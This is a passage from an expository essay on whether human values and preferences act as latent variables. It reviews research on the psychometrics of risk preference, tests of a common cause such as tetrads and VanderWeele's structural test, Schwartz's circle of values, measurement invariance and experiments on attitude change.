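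This has the structure of a reflective model. In the person's own model, values cause the reward signals, and aversions and drugs are sources of error. It also models one individual, so it needs no assumption that people resemble each other. Choices come later, and according to a reply in the comments on the second post, people make them to maximize expected utility, averaging over their uncertainty about their values. Mara's choice of flat is then direct evidence of her estimate of her values, and only indirect evidence of the values themselves. We can therefore say that she really prefers the dark flat, in the sense that her estimate favours it, but is mistaken about what she values.

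In the first post, Wentworth and Lorell describe values as a "high-level cognitive structure" in the person's mind. The second, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), is much less realist. Its example is a computer-generated video of a strange object called a squirgle. No such object exists, but viewers can recognise it from one scene to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. The squirgle is "a thing" to the extent that treating the images as pictures of one object makes them easier to predict and compress. On this view, values are likewise real to the extent that we can compactly describe a person's reward signals as coming from a consistent valuation.

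Borsboom and colleagues left constructivists to explain how someone can be wrong about something that has no independent existence. The comparison with the squirgle and Harry Potter is a fairly good attempt. A viewer who says the squirgle has no scratch is wrong, as is a reader who says Harry Potter has no scar. Similarly, Mara is wrong about her values if another valuation would account for her reward signals much better than the one she believes in.

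But whether the model is reflective depends on whose point of view we take. In Mara's own model, the arrows run from her values to her reward signals. In her brain, the signals come from her senses, hormones and memories, and no separate state called her values helps to produce them. In an ordinary reflective model, changing the indicators does not change the latent variable. Yet Wentworth and Lorell say that when ageing or pregnancy changes people's reward signals for a long time, it makes sense to say that their values have changed. On this account, changes in the signals determine changes in the values, as with a formative variable. So it is a reflective model without entity realism only as a description of how people think about themselves, and is closer to a summary as a description of what values are.

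The summary need not be exact. A reply in the comments gives the example of a gas model in which a temperature parameter determines how widely the particles' speeds vary. Someone who knew every particle's velocity would still be slightly uncertain about the parameter, even though the model contains nothing else to observe. A person's complete history of reward signals could leave their values slightly uncertain in the same way. Another commenter thinks the post's title suggests that values correspond to something physical, while the post argues only that they are useful for prediction. That seems fair, and it puts Wentworth and Lorell closer to Peterson's empiricism than to Borsboom's realism.

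Other commenters question whether the account can distinguish a change in values from a change in circumstances. Rats normally dislike very salty water but find it rewarding when they are short of salt. One commenter prefers to say that the rats value a stable internal balance throughout. The reply is that this is correct if one unchanging valuation compresses the signals better than two successive ones. The criterion is sensible, but the result depends on how we describe the options, as it did with tea before a stressful meeting.

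The account of unreliable signals is more doubtful. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to half of a television screen turning blue, which viewers attribute to a broken television rather than a change in the squirgle. A commenter points out that some people say they love the drug, while others say it hijacks them. The commenter thinks these people differ in whether they like the idea of themselves pursuing the drug, not in whether they have detected a fault. If that is right, deciding which signals count as errors already involves a judgement about what one values. The coffee mug experiment raised a similar problem.

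One commenter imagines losing all reward signals and receiving a device that can program new ones. Most people would presumably try to restore their old enjoyments and aversions from what they remember of their values. Their values would then determine the signals. The reply compares this with a messaging company that loses its database and rebuilds it from a temporary copy. The database is still the normal source of the messages. This comparison defends the account of ordinary cases, but it doesn't explain what would make the restored signals correct. If values are only whatever best summarises the signals, a person who programmed a love of paperclips would soon value paperclips and would have made no mistake.

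Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that someone's reward signals might not compress well. If so, a sceptic would be right that the person's beliefs about their values refer to nothing. Neither post tests this, and the answer could differ from person to person. Mara's signals might closely fit a single valuation, while Joe's might fit one that puts health first about as well as one that puts small pleasures first. In that case, neither his regret at the mirror nor his regret at the counter would be a discovery about what he really values.

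## Whether measures of risk preference agree

Researchers have probably measured risk preference in more ways than any other preference. Economists usually mean by it a taste for gambles with more variable payoffs, while psychologists mean a tendency to do rewarding things that could end badly, such as smoking or driving fast. Researchers in both fields often use the measures interchangeably, as if one characteristic lay behind them all. If one did, risk preference would be a reflective variable, and its measures ought to agree.

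Researchers use three kinds of indicators of risk preference. Propensity measures ask people how willing they are to take risks, in general or in one area of life. Frequency measures ask how often they do something risky, such as drinking alcohol. Behavioural measures have people choose between lotteries or play a game, often for real money. In one popular game, players earn a little more each time they pump a simulated balloon, but the balloon may burst.

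### Stability and agreement in 57 samples

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, looked for surveys that had questioned the same people about risk more than once. They found usable data in 33 surveys, with 57 samples, 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. They correlated respondents' scores on each measure with their later scores on the same measure, and with their scores on other measures completed at the same time.

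To describe stability, they used a model in which the correlation between two tests t years apart is

r(t) = rel × [1 − c × (1 − sᵗ)]

The reliability, rel, is the correlation the model predicts for an immediate retest. The number c is the share of the reliable differences between people that can change, and s is how well those changeable differences carry over from one year to the next. If rel is 0.6, c is 0.5 and s is 0.8, the predicted retest correlation falls to 0.40 after five years but never goes below 0.30.

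Reliability averaged 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural measures. Among frequency measures, it ranged from 0.18 for unethical conduct to 0.91 for smoking. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, had earlier estimated that a person's choices between lotteries five years apart correlate at about 0.2, and their self-reports at about 0.5. The self-report correlation barely declined over ten years, so self-reports are only slightly less stable than major personality traits.

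Different measures of risk preference agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.17. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a rule of thumb that measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more. Two propensity measures correlated at 0.41 on average, but a propensity measure and a behavioural one correlated at only 0.15. Pairs agreed better when both measures were of the same kind, and better still when both concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment.

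### Thirty-nine measures in one day

Long-running surveys rarely include many behavioural tasks, so most of these correlations come from people who completed only a few measures. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures to each of 1,507 healthy young adults in Basel and Berlin during a day-long session. These were 22 propensity measures, eight frequency measures and nine behavioural measures from eight tasks. Participants could earn or lose money on seven of the tasks.

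The table compares the average correlations in the two studies. Frey and colleagues first removed differences due to age, sex and city.

| Pair of measures | Bagaïni and colleagues | Frey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two propensity measures | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Two frequency measures | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Two behavioural measures | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Propensity and behavioural | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Propensity and frequency | 0.06 | 0.13 |
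| Frequency and behavioural | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The two studies disagree about whether people's stated willingness to take risks correlates more strongly with their habits or with their choices in the laboratory. The mix of topics may explain this. Habits also depend on opportunity, since someone without a car can't drive dangerously. But all the correlations between different kinds of measure are low in both studies.

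A correlation could miss a consistent relationship that isn't linear. To check for one, Frey and colleagues ranked participants from 1 to 1,507 on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. If the measures agreed perfectly, the averages would be spread evenly over the whole range. If the measures were unrelated, nearly everyone's average would be near the middle. The averages for the behavioural measures were bunched almost as closely as averages of random ranks would be. The averages for the propensity measures fell between the two extremes.

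### The general factor

Despite these low correlations, Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference, which they call R. They used a bifactor model, in which each measure can depend on a general factor and also on a more specific one:

Xᵢ = λᵢR + μᵢF + εᵢ

R can affect every measure, while each F affects only a group of them. The factors are uncorrelated, so each F explains only what its measures have in common beyond what R explains.

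Suppose two questionnaires about dangerous sports each load 0.6 on R and 0.5 on a factor for recreational risks. Their correlation is 0.6² + 0.5², or 0.61. A questionnaire about investments that loads 0.6 on R and zero on the recreational factor correlates with each of them at 0.36. Among people with the same R, the two sports questionnaires still correlate at 0.39, so R alone doesn't give local independence.

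The model of the Basel and Berlin data had seven specific factors, including health, finance, recreation and traffic. Together with the general factor, R, they explained 31 per cent of the variance in the measures. R accounted for 61 per cent of the explained variance, or only about 19 per cent of the total. It explained a good deal of the variance in many self-reports, including reports of actual habits, but little or none in the behavioural tasks. One specific factor covered several of the lottery tasks, but no factor covered a wider range of the behavioural tasks.

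Frey and colleagues also fitted a stricter model that kept only measures with strong loadings. It explained 53 per cent of the variance, half of that through the general factor, R, but only 13 of the 39 measures remained, and none was behavioural. R therefore mostly captures what people say about themselves.

R is very stable over time. In Berlin, 109 participants repeated all the measures after six months. Their scores on R correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores, compared with averages of 0.68 for single propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for behavioural measures. Frey and colleagues argue that averaging out noise can't fully explain R's greater stability, because the factor that combined several lottery tasks was not much more stable than the tasks themselves. They conclude that R reflects a lasting trait. The result is good evidence that something about people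 lasts, but R would also be stable if it were a composite of lasting habits and opinions.

### Why the tasks disagree

One explanation comes from the constructed-preferences approach, which Frey and colleagues discuss. It holds that people form a risk preference in response to the question in front of them, using whatever cues and memories it brings to mind, rather than arriving at the laboratory with one ready-made. A table of lotteries with stated probabilities brings different considerations to mind than a balloon that might burst, so Mara could take risks in one task and avoid them in the other without misreporting anything.

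The retest results fit this explanation fairly well. Scores on the same behavioural measure six months apart had an average correlation of 0.46, while scores on different behavioural measures taken on the same day had an average correlation of only 0.08. If people answered at random, both figures would be near zero. Instead, each task seems to produce a somewhat repeatable response that has little to do with responses to the other tasks. In a reflective model, each task would then need its own latent variable.

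Mata and colleagues report that correlations between tasks did not increase when Pedroni and others described people's choices with the parameters of expected utility theory and prospect theory instead of raw scores. These models of how people decide might have uncovered a common preference if raw scores were too crude to show one.

Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the tasks. Crosetto and Filippin (2016), in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, simulated people with known preferences and found that the mechanics of the tasks alone would produce different estimates. Real participants' estimates differed by more than the simulations could explain. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave the same people four common tasks, and their estimates also differed considerably. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that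 only choices can reveal someone's risk aversion, but an economist who agrees still has to decide which choices to use. The low correlations show that people's order changes from task to task, which is a bigger problem than if a task made everyone look bolder by the same amount.

Another possibility is that lottery tasks partly measure how good people are with numbers. Millroth, Juslin and colleagues (2020), in *Preference or ability*, gave 213 Swedish adults seven behavioural and six self-report measures of risk preference, along with many tests of personality and ability. None of the 42 pairs of a behavioural measure and a self-report showed strong evidence of a correlation. Behavioural measures that correlated with anything tended to correlate with mental abilities, while the self-reports grouped with the personality measures.

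Millroth and colleagues then compared three models. The best one grouped the behavioural measures with mental abilities and the self-reports with personality, and it did better than a model with a common risk trait. But the sample was small for such a comparison, and even the best model fitted poorly on one of the two indices they used. Frey and colleagues found only a weak link between skill with numbers and the lottery factor, and none with R. Ability probably contributes to the disagreement, but it is unlikely to explain why a balloon game and a card game disagree.

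The money at stake may also have been too small for participants to care about, but propensity questions agree better with one another even though they offer no money.

### Correcting for noise

Noise lowers the correlation between two measures even if they have exactly the same cause. Suppose each measure of risk preference equals a true score plus an independent error. Two versions of the same measure then share only the true score, so the correlation between them is the share of the variance that isn't error, which is the reliability. The correlation between two different measures is

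observed correlation = true correlation × √(relₓ × relᵧ)

If two lottery tasks each have a reliability of 0.5 and their true scores correlate at 0.6, we will observe a correlation of 0.3. If we know the reliabilities, we can recover the true correlation by dividing 0.3 by 0.5, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

In *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to 4,282 Dutch workers. They asked the workers the same four questions about their willingness to take risks in two survey waves. The workers also completed four kinds of incentivised task, three of them in two versions. In one kind, they chose repeatedly between a lottery and a sum of money that rose with each choice, and the researchers counted how often they chose the lottery.

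With two versions of a measure, X₁ and X₂, researchers can predict X₁ from X₂ and use only the predicted values. These values leave out the error in X₁ because that error is independent of X₂. Researchers can then swap the roles of the two versions and combine the results to use all the data.

The correction greatly increased the correlations between similar measures. The correlation between two kinds of lottery list, each with two versions, rose from 0.29 to 0.60. The correlation between the questions about risk in general and risk in financial matters rose from 0.62 to 0.94, so apart from noise they measure nearly the same thing. But correlations between tasks and questions rose only from 0.07–0.26 to 0.11–0.39. Even at 0.39, true scores on one measure account for only 15 per cent of the variance in true scores on the other.

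The "true score" here is whatever a method measures repeatably, which need not be a preference. If someone always switches from the lottery to the sure amount halfway down the list, this habit will affect their answers on both versions of the list, and the correction will treat it as part of the true score. Such a habit could keep the corrected correlations low. The correction rules out noise as the reason for the remaining gap, but it doesn't establish which of the two methods, if either, measures what people prefer.

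We can apply the same correction to the averages in the meta-analysis. If behavioural measures have a reliability of 0.25, two with identical true scores would correlate at only 0.25. The observed correlation of 0.20 between behavioural measures would therefore correspond to a true correlation of 0.80, and the 0.15 between propensity and behavioural measures to 0.38. In the Basel–Berlin data, the same calculation gives 0.17 between behavioural measures and 0.11 between propensity and behavioural measures. Tasks in the meta-analysis were nearly all about money, while the Basel–Berlin tasks also included balloons, cards and traffic, so we would expect them to have less in common. These figures are approximate, because correcting for low reliability can greatly inflate correlations.

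Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. They take this as evidence that unreliability isn't the main reason measures disagree. Fairly reliable measures can disagree, since propensity and frequency measures both have an average reliability of about 0.6 but correlate at only 0.06. But noise may still hide much of the agreement between similar lottery tasks, as the Dutch results suggest.

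The average correlations also provide a test that doesn't require estimates of reliability. If one variable caused all the measures, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings, which already reflect the effect of noise. In Basel and Berlin, the average correlations of 0.20 between self-reports and 0.08 between tasks imply typical loadings of √0.20 and √0.08. A self-report and a task should then correlate at about √(0.20 × 0.08), or 0.13, but the actual average was 0.06. In the meta-analysis, the predicted correlation is 0.29 and the actual one is 0.15. In both studies, measures of different kinds correlate about half as strongly as a single common cause would imply. A common cause could still exist if self-reports also share something else, such as a style of answering, but then one latent variable isn't enough.

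Bokern and colleagues also compared the measures with real-life behaviour, mostly using government records of people's finances and employment. Each of the four questions was related to at least six of seven outcomes, while no task was related to more than three. People one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments, compared with an ownership rate of 30 per cent in the whole sample. Restricting the analysis to people who clearly understood the tasks made only a modest difference.

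Incentivised choices do still sometimes predict behaviour. In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) used them to measure prudence and temperance in 658 adolescents. Prudence is roughly a preference for facing a risk when one is well off rather than badly off, and temperance is a preference for not facing several risks at once. Both were strongly related to behaviour in areas such as health, addiction and finance. Perhaps some of the usual tasks predict behaviour poorly because they measure the wrong aspect of risk preference.

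### How much one measure reveals about another

To compare these results with the requirements for a natural latent, we can convert the correlations into bits. If two variables are jointly normal, the information they share is

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

For a correlation of 0.20, this is −½ log₂ 0.96, or about 0.03 bits. The last column of the table shows how often two measures would put a person in the same half of the population. Unrelated measures would do so 50 per cent of the time.

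| Measures | Correlation | Shared information (bits) | Same half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity and behavioural, Basel–Berlin | 0.06 | 0.003 | 52% |
| Two behavioural, Basel–Berlin | 0.08 | 0.005 | 53% |
| Two propensity, Basel–Berlin | 0.20 | 0.03 | 56% |
| Task and question, highest corrected value in the Dutch study | 0.39 | 0.12 | 63% |
| R and R six months later | 0.85 | 0.92 | 82% |

The information two measures share falls faster than their correlation. A correlation of 0.20 is about three times as large as one of 0.06 but corresponds to about eleven times as much shared information. If two measures don't follow a joint normal distribution, they may share more information than the formula suggests, although the analysis of ranks shows no sign of this for the behavioural measures.

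Strict redundancy requires a measure to determine R exactly, which no measure could do because R is continuous. If we only want to know whether someone is in the upper or lower half of the population on R, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. R explains an average of 19 per cent of the variance in a measure, and a measure at that average would leave 0.91 bits. Frey and colleagues recommend a questionnaire about health risks as a short substitute for R because it correlates with R at 0.79, but it still leaves 0.63 bits.

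A general factor can exist anyway because small amounts of agreement add up over many measures. If n measures have an average correlation of r, we can expect the sum of n of them to correlate with the sum of another n at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For single propensity measures, r is 0.20, so one measure predicts almost nothing about another. If we divide the 22 propensity measures into two blocks of 11, the formula gives a correlation of 0.73 between the blocks, so each block predicts the other fairly well. We would need about 32 behavioural measures in each block to reach the same correlation, and Frey and colleagues had nine in total.

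The choice of blocks also affects mediation. The two sports questionnaires remain correlated given R, so they should be in the same block. If one block contains all the measures of recreational risk and the other all those of financial risk, R is more likely to explain what the blocks share. R is therefore at best a rough natural latent over large, well-chosen blocks of self-reports. The evidence doesn't support a natural latent over self-reports and laboratory choices together.

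### Other explanations of the general factor

In the bifactor model, the arrows run from R to the measures, but the model's good fit doesn't show that this direction is correct. The model also describes differences between people, so R need not be a cause within any individual.

*How people know their risk preference* proposes that people use their own experience to infer how willing they are to take risks. If Mara were asked whether she is a risk-taker, she might remember that she smokes, once invested in a friend's restaurant and has never dared to ski. Her answer would then summarise what she has done, as in a formative model. Frey and colleagues likewise suggest that different questionnaires agree because people consult similar memories to answer them. Those memories are a common cause of the answers, but a preference need not have caused the behaviour people remember. If a colleague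 talked Mara into skiing and she then began to call herself a risk-taker, her behaviour would have changed her stated preference.

R could also be a composite researchers construct from the measures. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends this interpretation for life history strategy, a concept from evolutionary biology that psychologists apply to a cluster of traits related to growth, reproduction and survival. No single mechanism is known to produce that cluster, so its general factor describes the correlations without explaining them. The same may be true of R. A bank could still use R to predict which customers will buy shares, but this wouldn't show that raising a customer's R would make them buy.

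Finally, the measures could influence one another. Smoking and drinking often go together at parties, where people may also meet friends who invite them to do other risky things. Frey and colleagues note that psychologists still disagree about what produces the general factor of intelligence, and the mutualism model explains that factor without a common cause. If risky habits and attitudes form a network, the correlations suggest that most of its links are weak. One self-report gives only 0.03 bits of information about another, whereas in the strongly linked networks that produce natural latents, one reaction nearly determines the rest.

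An experiment could help distinguish these explanations. If a programme helped people stop smoking without changing their general attitude to risk, a reflective model would predict no change in their drinking or their stated willingness to take risks. If smoking encourages drinking, they should also drink less. If people infer their attitudes from their habits, they should eventually describe themselves as more cautious.

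## Tests of a common cause behind values and attitudes

Answers to questions about life satisfaction, or about a single value such as tradition, tend to correlate with one another much more strongly than measures of risk preference do. A common cause could produce these correlations, but so could a network or a shared style of answering. Researchers can test for a common cause because it also constrains the pattern of the correlations, how each question relates to other facts about people, and what happens when something changes one answer.

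### The vanishing tetrad test

A tetrad is the difference between two products of covariances among four variables, as Bollen and Ting (1998) explain in *Bootstrapping a Test Statistic for Vanishing Tetrads*. If the four variables have a single common cause and independent errors, every tetrad is zero, or "vanishes". Suppose four questions have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, and we can pair the four questions in three ways:

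| Pairs of questions | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 0.56 × 0.30 | 0.168 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 0.48 × 0.35 | 0.168 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 0.40 × 0.42 | 0.168 |

If questions 1 and 2 also share a phrase that raises their correlation to 0.66, the first product becomes 0.198 and the other two stay the same. This difference suggests an extra connection between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4. If each answer instead influenced only the next one, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring answers, the products would be 0.25, 0.06 and 0.06. The average correlations for risk preference failed a rough version of this test.

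Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, use tetrads to distinguish reflective indicators from causal ones. A formative model allows any correlations among its indicators, so it doesn't require the tetrads to vanish. If they clearly don't vanish, a reflective model with one latent variable and independent errors is wrong. Bollen, Lennox and Dahly (2009) apply the test to health-related quality of life, where the direction of causation is often in doubt. Pain, for example, could easily be a cause of poor quality of life rather than a sign of it.

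Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Causal indicators may satisfy it by chance, and they always do if they are uncorrelated. A set of answers could also pass because the first answer causes the other three. If its correlations with them were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, all three products would be 0.21. In a network where all the reactions have the same thresholds and links, every correlation is the same, so every tetrad vanishes.

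The test can also be unreliable in practice. In simulations, Bollen and Ting found that their test statistic departed further from its theoretical distribution in smaller samples and with more tetrads, and even five questions produce 15 tetrads.

### Adding an outcome

A one-factor model can fit the correlations among a set of questions even if its latent variable has no effect on anything else. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, therefore distinguish the basic claim that the factor model describes the answers from a structural claim. The structural claim adds that the answers are related to everything else only through the latent variable.

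The structural claim has a testable consequence. Let Z be any other variable, such as whether someone dies in the next four years. The errors in the answers then tell us nothing about Z, so

[E(Xᵢ | Z = 1) − E(Xᵢ | Z = 0)] / λᵢ

must be the same for every question i. If people who die had been 0.2 units lower on the latent variable, they should have scored 0.16, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10 lower on our four questions. This is the tetrad test again, with Z in place of one of the questions. It doesn't matter whether the latent variable causes Z. If poverty both shortens lives and makes people dissatisfied, the differences should still be proportional to the loadings.

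VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. An earlier analysis by Kim and colleagues had followed 12,998 participants in the Health and Retirement Study. Over four years, the most satisfied third had 0.74 times the risk of death of the least satisfied third, after adjustment for many other characteristics. The separate statements gave these relative risks:

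| Statement | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|
| My life is close to my ideal | 0.75 |
| My conditions of life are excellent | 0.79 |
| I am satisfied with my life | 0.72 |
| I have the important things I want | 0.85 |
| I would change almost nothing if I lived again | 0.98 |

The last statement looks different, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 1.16, so the table is inconclusive. The formal test gives much stronger evidence against the structural claim. In data from 12,135 people, the test statistic was 57.25, when it should average 4 if the claim is true. A value that high would then occur by chance about once in 90 billion trials. A second version of the test, which doesn't need estimates of the loadings, compared four groups defined by survival and earlier exercise. Its statistic was 141.73, when the expected average was 8.

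These results are strong evidence against the structural claim, though samples this large would reveal even a modest departure from it. The test also assumes that answers increase linearly with the latent variable, which a seven-point scale can only approximate. And it doesn't show which alternative is right. The statements might have separate effects, or there might be two latent variables, perhaps satisfaction and absence of regret. Without the last statement, the rest might fit the structural claim for mortality, but VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that other outcomes could still reveal differences.

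*Connecting the dots*, a 2024 network study of wellbeing, describes work by Bjørndal and colleagues on how life satisfaction relates to people's surroundings. Of the four statements they used, those about living conditions and important things had the strongest links to factors such as trust in the public sector. This was not a formal test of proportionality, but we would not expect this difference if a single latent variable lay behind all four statements.

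Recent factor and network studies of life satisfaction do less to separate the explanations. *New Psychometric Evidence of the Life Satisfaction Scale in Older Adults* (2024) used a network method on answers from older Peruvians and found one dimension. A one-factor model then fitted the same answers well, with a comparative fit index of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. We should expect the two results to agree, since network and factor models can match exactly. *Network analysis of frailty, sleep quality, and life satisfaction in older patients* (2026) found strong links among the five life satisfaction statements, but cautions that these links may partly reflect the similarity of statements from the same scale.

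*Mapping quality of life in Norway* (2026) analysed 15,148 responses as a network of 14 constructs. The Satisfaction with Life Scale was the most central by one measure, and a short checklist of distress connected the negative constructs with the positive ones. But each construct is a single node in this network, so it can't be used to test whether the life satisfaction answers have one cause or several.

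### Constructed measures

VanderWeele thinks, more generally, that the facts that matter causally behind a psychological measure almost always have many dimensions. Religious services, for example, differ in length, content and style, so even a single question about attendance reflects a mixture of things. The underlying facts cause people's answers, which researchers then combine into a score that he calls a constructed measure.

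He argues that reflective models correctly treat the answers as effects of something, but wrongly reduce it to one variable. In his view, the score is a function of the answers, as formative models assume, but it should not be identified with the reality behind them. Which model seems natural may depend on the questions. We can measure life satisfaction with five overall judgements, which look like reflective indicators, or with separate questions about work, family, health and money, which look like parts of an index.

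A constructed measure can still have a causal interpretation. Suppose people get one point for attending religious services or belonging to a club. Among people with no points, 12 per cent develop heart disease. Clubs make no difference, but services lower the risk to 8 per cent. If a quarter of the people with one point attend services and the rest belong to clubs, their average risk is 11 per cent. VanderWeele would interpret the difference of one percentage point as the result of an imaginary trial in which each person in one arm is assigned the activity of a randomly chosen person with one point, and people in the other arm are assigned neither activity. In a population where three-quarters of the people with one point attend services, the same trial would give a difference of three percentage points.

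The interpretation requires researchers to adjust for anything else that affects both activities and health. It is also of limited use for planning interventions, because the score doesn't show which activity helps. VanderWeele therefore recommends defining the concept first, deriving the questions from the definition, and examining how each question relates to outcomes.

His "almost always" goes beyond the few scales he discusses, but his account fits preferences fairly well. Mara's ratings and rent offers may come from many partial evaluations of light, noise and distance. However, she can sign only one lease, so she has to combine them at least for that choice. The causes of her answers could have many dimensions even if one comparison settles the lease.

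### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as goals that guide people's lives across situations and differ in importance. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) examine his latest questionnaire in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. It has 57 one-sentence descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values. The three for achievement describe a person who wants to have ambitions, one who wants to be successful, and one who wants others to recognise what they achieve. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

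An earlier questionnaire asked people to rate abstract values directly, but it worked less well with adolescents and people with less education. The new questionnaire never mentions values, because people may not have put theirs into words.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as pleasure and excitement, are compatible because one action can serve both. Values on opposite sides, such as excitement and security, usually conflict. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested this with 53,472 people in 49 groups, using a map that places values closer together the more strongly they correlate. When all the groups were combined, the 19 values appeared in exactly the predicted order. One dimension of the map was similar in all 49 groups. The other was similar in 40 and clearly different in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines.

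Before drawing the map, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, to remove any tendency to call everything important. This forces some values to correlate negatively. If 19 scores vary equally and always sum to zero, their average correlation is −1/18, or about −0.06. But the subtraction doesn't explain why the values fall in the predicted order.

A single common cause can't produce a circular pattern of correlations among values. Suppose four values are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are uncorrelated, and opposites correlate at −0.4. Multiplying the correlations of the two opposite pairs gives 0.16, while the other two products are zero, so the tetrads don't all vanish as they would under a single common cause. Two independent latent variables could produce this pattern, one contrasting openness to change with conservation and the other contrasting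 self-enhancement with concern for others. A network in which compatible values strengthen one another and conflicting ones weaken one another could also produce it.

Each value could still be the common cause of the answers to its own three questions. A tetrad test needs at least four questions, so it can't check this for one value alone. But Schwartz and Cieciuch's factor models include several values at once, so they also constrain the correlations between questions about different values. The model for values concerned with the welfare of others fitted well in nearly every group. The model for achievement and power met all three standards of fit in only 22 of the 49 groups. In 13 groups, answers to the questions about ambition and success were more strongly correlated than the achievement factor could explain. The model fitted in every group after adjustments for such problems, but adjusting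 a model after seeing the data weakens the test.

Humility is the least convincing case of a common cause. Its three questions had an average reliability of 0.47, which implies a correlation of only about 0.23 between them, compared with 0.44 for a typical value. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also reports a reliability of 0.47 for humility among 9,590 people in China, and broadly the same circle of values, with some out of place. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility combines two motivations and that researchers may have to accept its low reliability. Low reliability is not a problem if humility is a composite of the three answers, but it is awkward if humility is supposed to cause them all.

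Schwartz and Cieciuch did not run an explicit tetrad test or check whether the questions about each value relate to outcomes in proportion to their loadings. Their evidence therefore supports their grouping of the questions more than it supports a common cause behind each group.

### Do the questions mean the same everywhere?

Researchers who compare countries need to know whether a questionnaire works in the same way in each. They call this measurement invariance and usually test it with a version of the reflective equation that includes an intercept, ν (nu):

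Xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

Configural invariance requires the same questions to belong to the same values in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-unit difference in a value makes the same difference to the answers in every country. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. If the intercept of a question is 3 in one country and 3.5 in another, people who hold the value equally strongly will give answers that differ by half a point on average, and comparing national averages will be misleading.

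In the 49 groups, metric invariance (equal loadings) mostly held, but scalar invariance (equal intercepts) failed. For values concerned with the welfare of others, the comparative fit index was 0.953 with no equality constraints, 0.947 with equal loadings and 0.877 with equal intercepts. A fall of more than 0.01 normally counts as failure. Researchers can therefore compare how values relate to other variables in different countries, but not how strongly people in each country hold those values on average.

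Stability over time is less certain. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* analysed answers from 374,565 people in the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2024. Only 17 of the 35 countries that took part more than once showed metric invariance over time. The value model also tended to fit less well over time, and the structure of values changed.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much of this kind of failure is an artefact of scales with fixed end points. On a scale from 1 to 6, the standard deviation can be as high as 2.5 when the mean answer is 3.5, but no higher than 0.98 when the mean is 5.8. Questions can therefore correlate differently in two countries just because one country's answers are clustered near one end of the scale.

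Welzel and colleagues also hold that value measurement follows a formative logic, so the items need not correlate in the same way everywhere. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that this claim lacks sufficient theoretical support and ignores the difficulty of validating formative measures. Their reply seems right for Schwartz's questions about wealth, which are close to paraphrases of one another, but it may not apply to an index that deliberately combines different attitudes.

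Neither passing nor failing these tests establishes whether the answers have a common cause. A network of values and attitudes that influence each other in the same way in every country would also produce equal loadings, and a real common cause could produce unequal ones if it affected answers differently in different languages.

### Changing one attitude or value

Experiments can provide evidence that surveys can't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse distinguished two ways opinions might be connected. Static constraint is how well we can predict one opinion from another. Dynamic constraint means that changing one opinion changes others. Coppock and Green (2022) used experiments to test for dynamic constraint in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*

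Researchers gave people either nothing to read or one of four newspaper opinion pieces, which argued for libertarian positions on transport, taxes, veterans' health care and banking. They then asked four questions on each topic. Two samples came from the public, with 3,001 and 2,524 people, and a third "elite" sample of 2,181 included congressional staff and journalists. The articles shifted opinions on their own topics by averages of 0.42, 0.25 and 0.22 standard deviations respectively. On the other topics, no average shift was larger than 0.02. Across all three samples, the effect on other topics was 1.4 per cent of the direct effect, with a confidence interval from −8 to 6 per cent.

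Coppock and Green conclude that the articles did not work by changing a broader belief system. But a belief system could still be a common cause of the opinions, since a reflective model also predicts that an article that directly changes only one opinion will leave the others unchanged. The lack of change in the other opinions is harder to explain with the Causal Attitude Network model.

How much the experiment counts against direct links between attitudes depends on how strong those links should be. In the two public samples, questions on different topics had average correlations of only 0.06 and 0.00, so there was little correlation to explain. Among the elites, the average was 0.22. If two attitudes influenced each other as abilities do in the mutualism model, this correlation would imply an indirect effect of about 11 per cent of the direct one, or about 30 per cent after a rough correction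 for noise. The estimate for the elites was 6 per cent, with an interval from −26 to 26 per cent, so the experiment can't rule out weak links.

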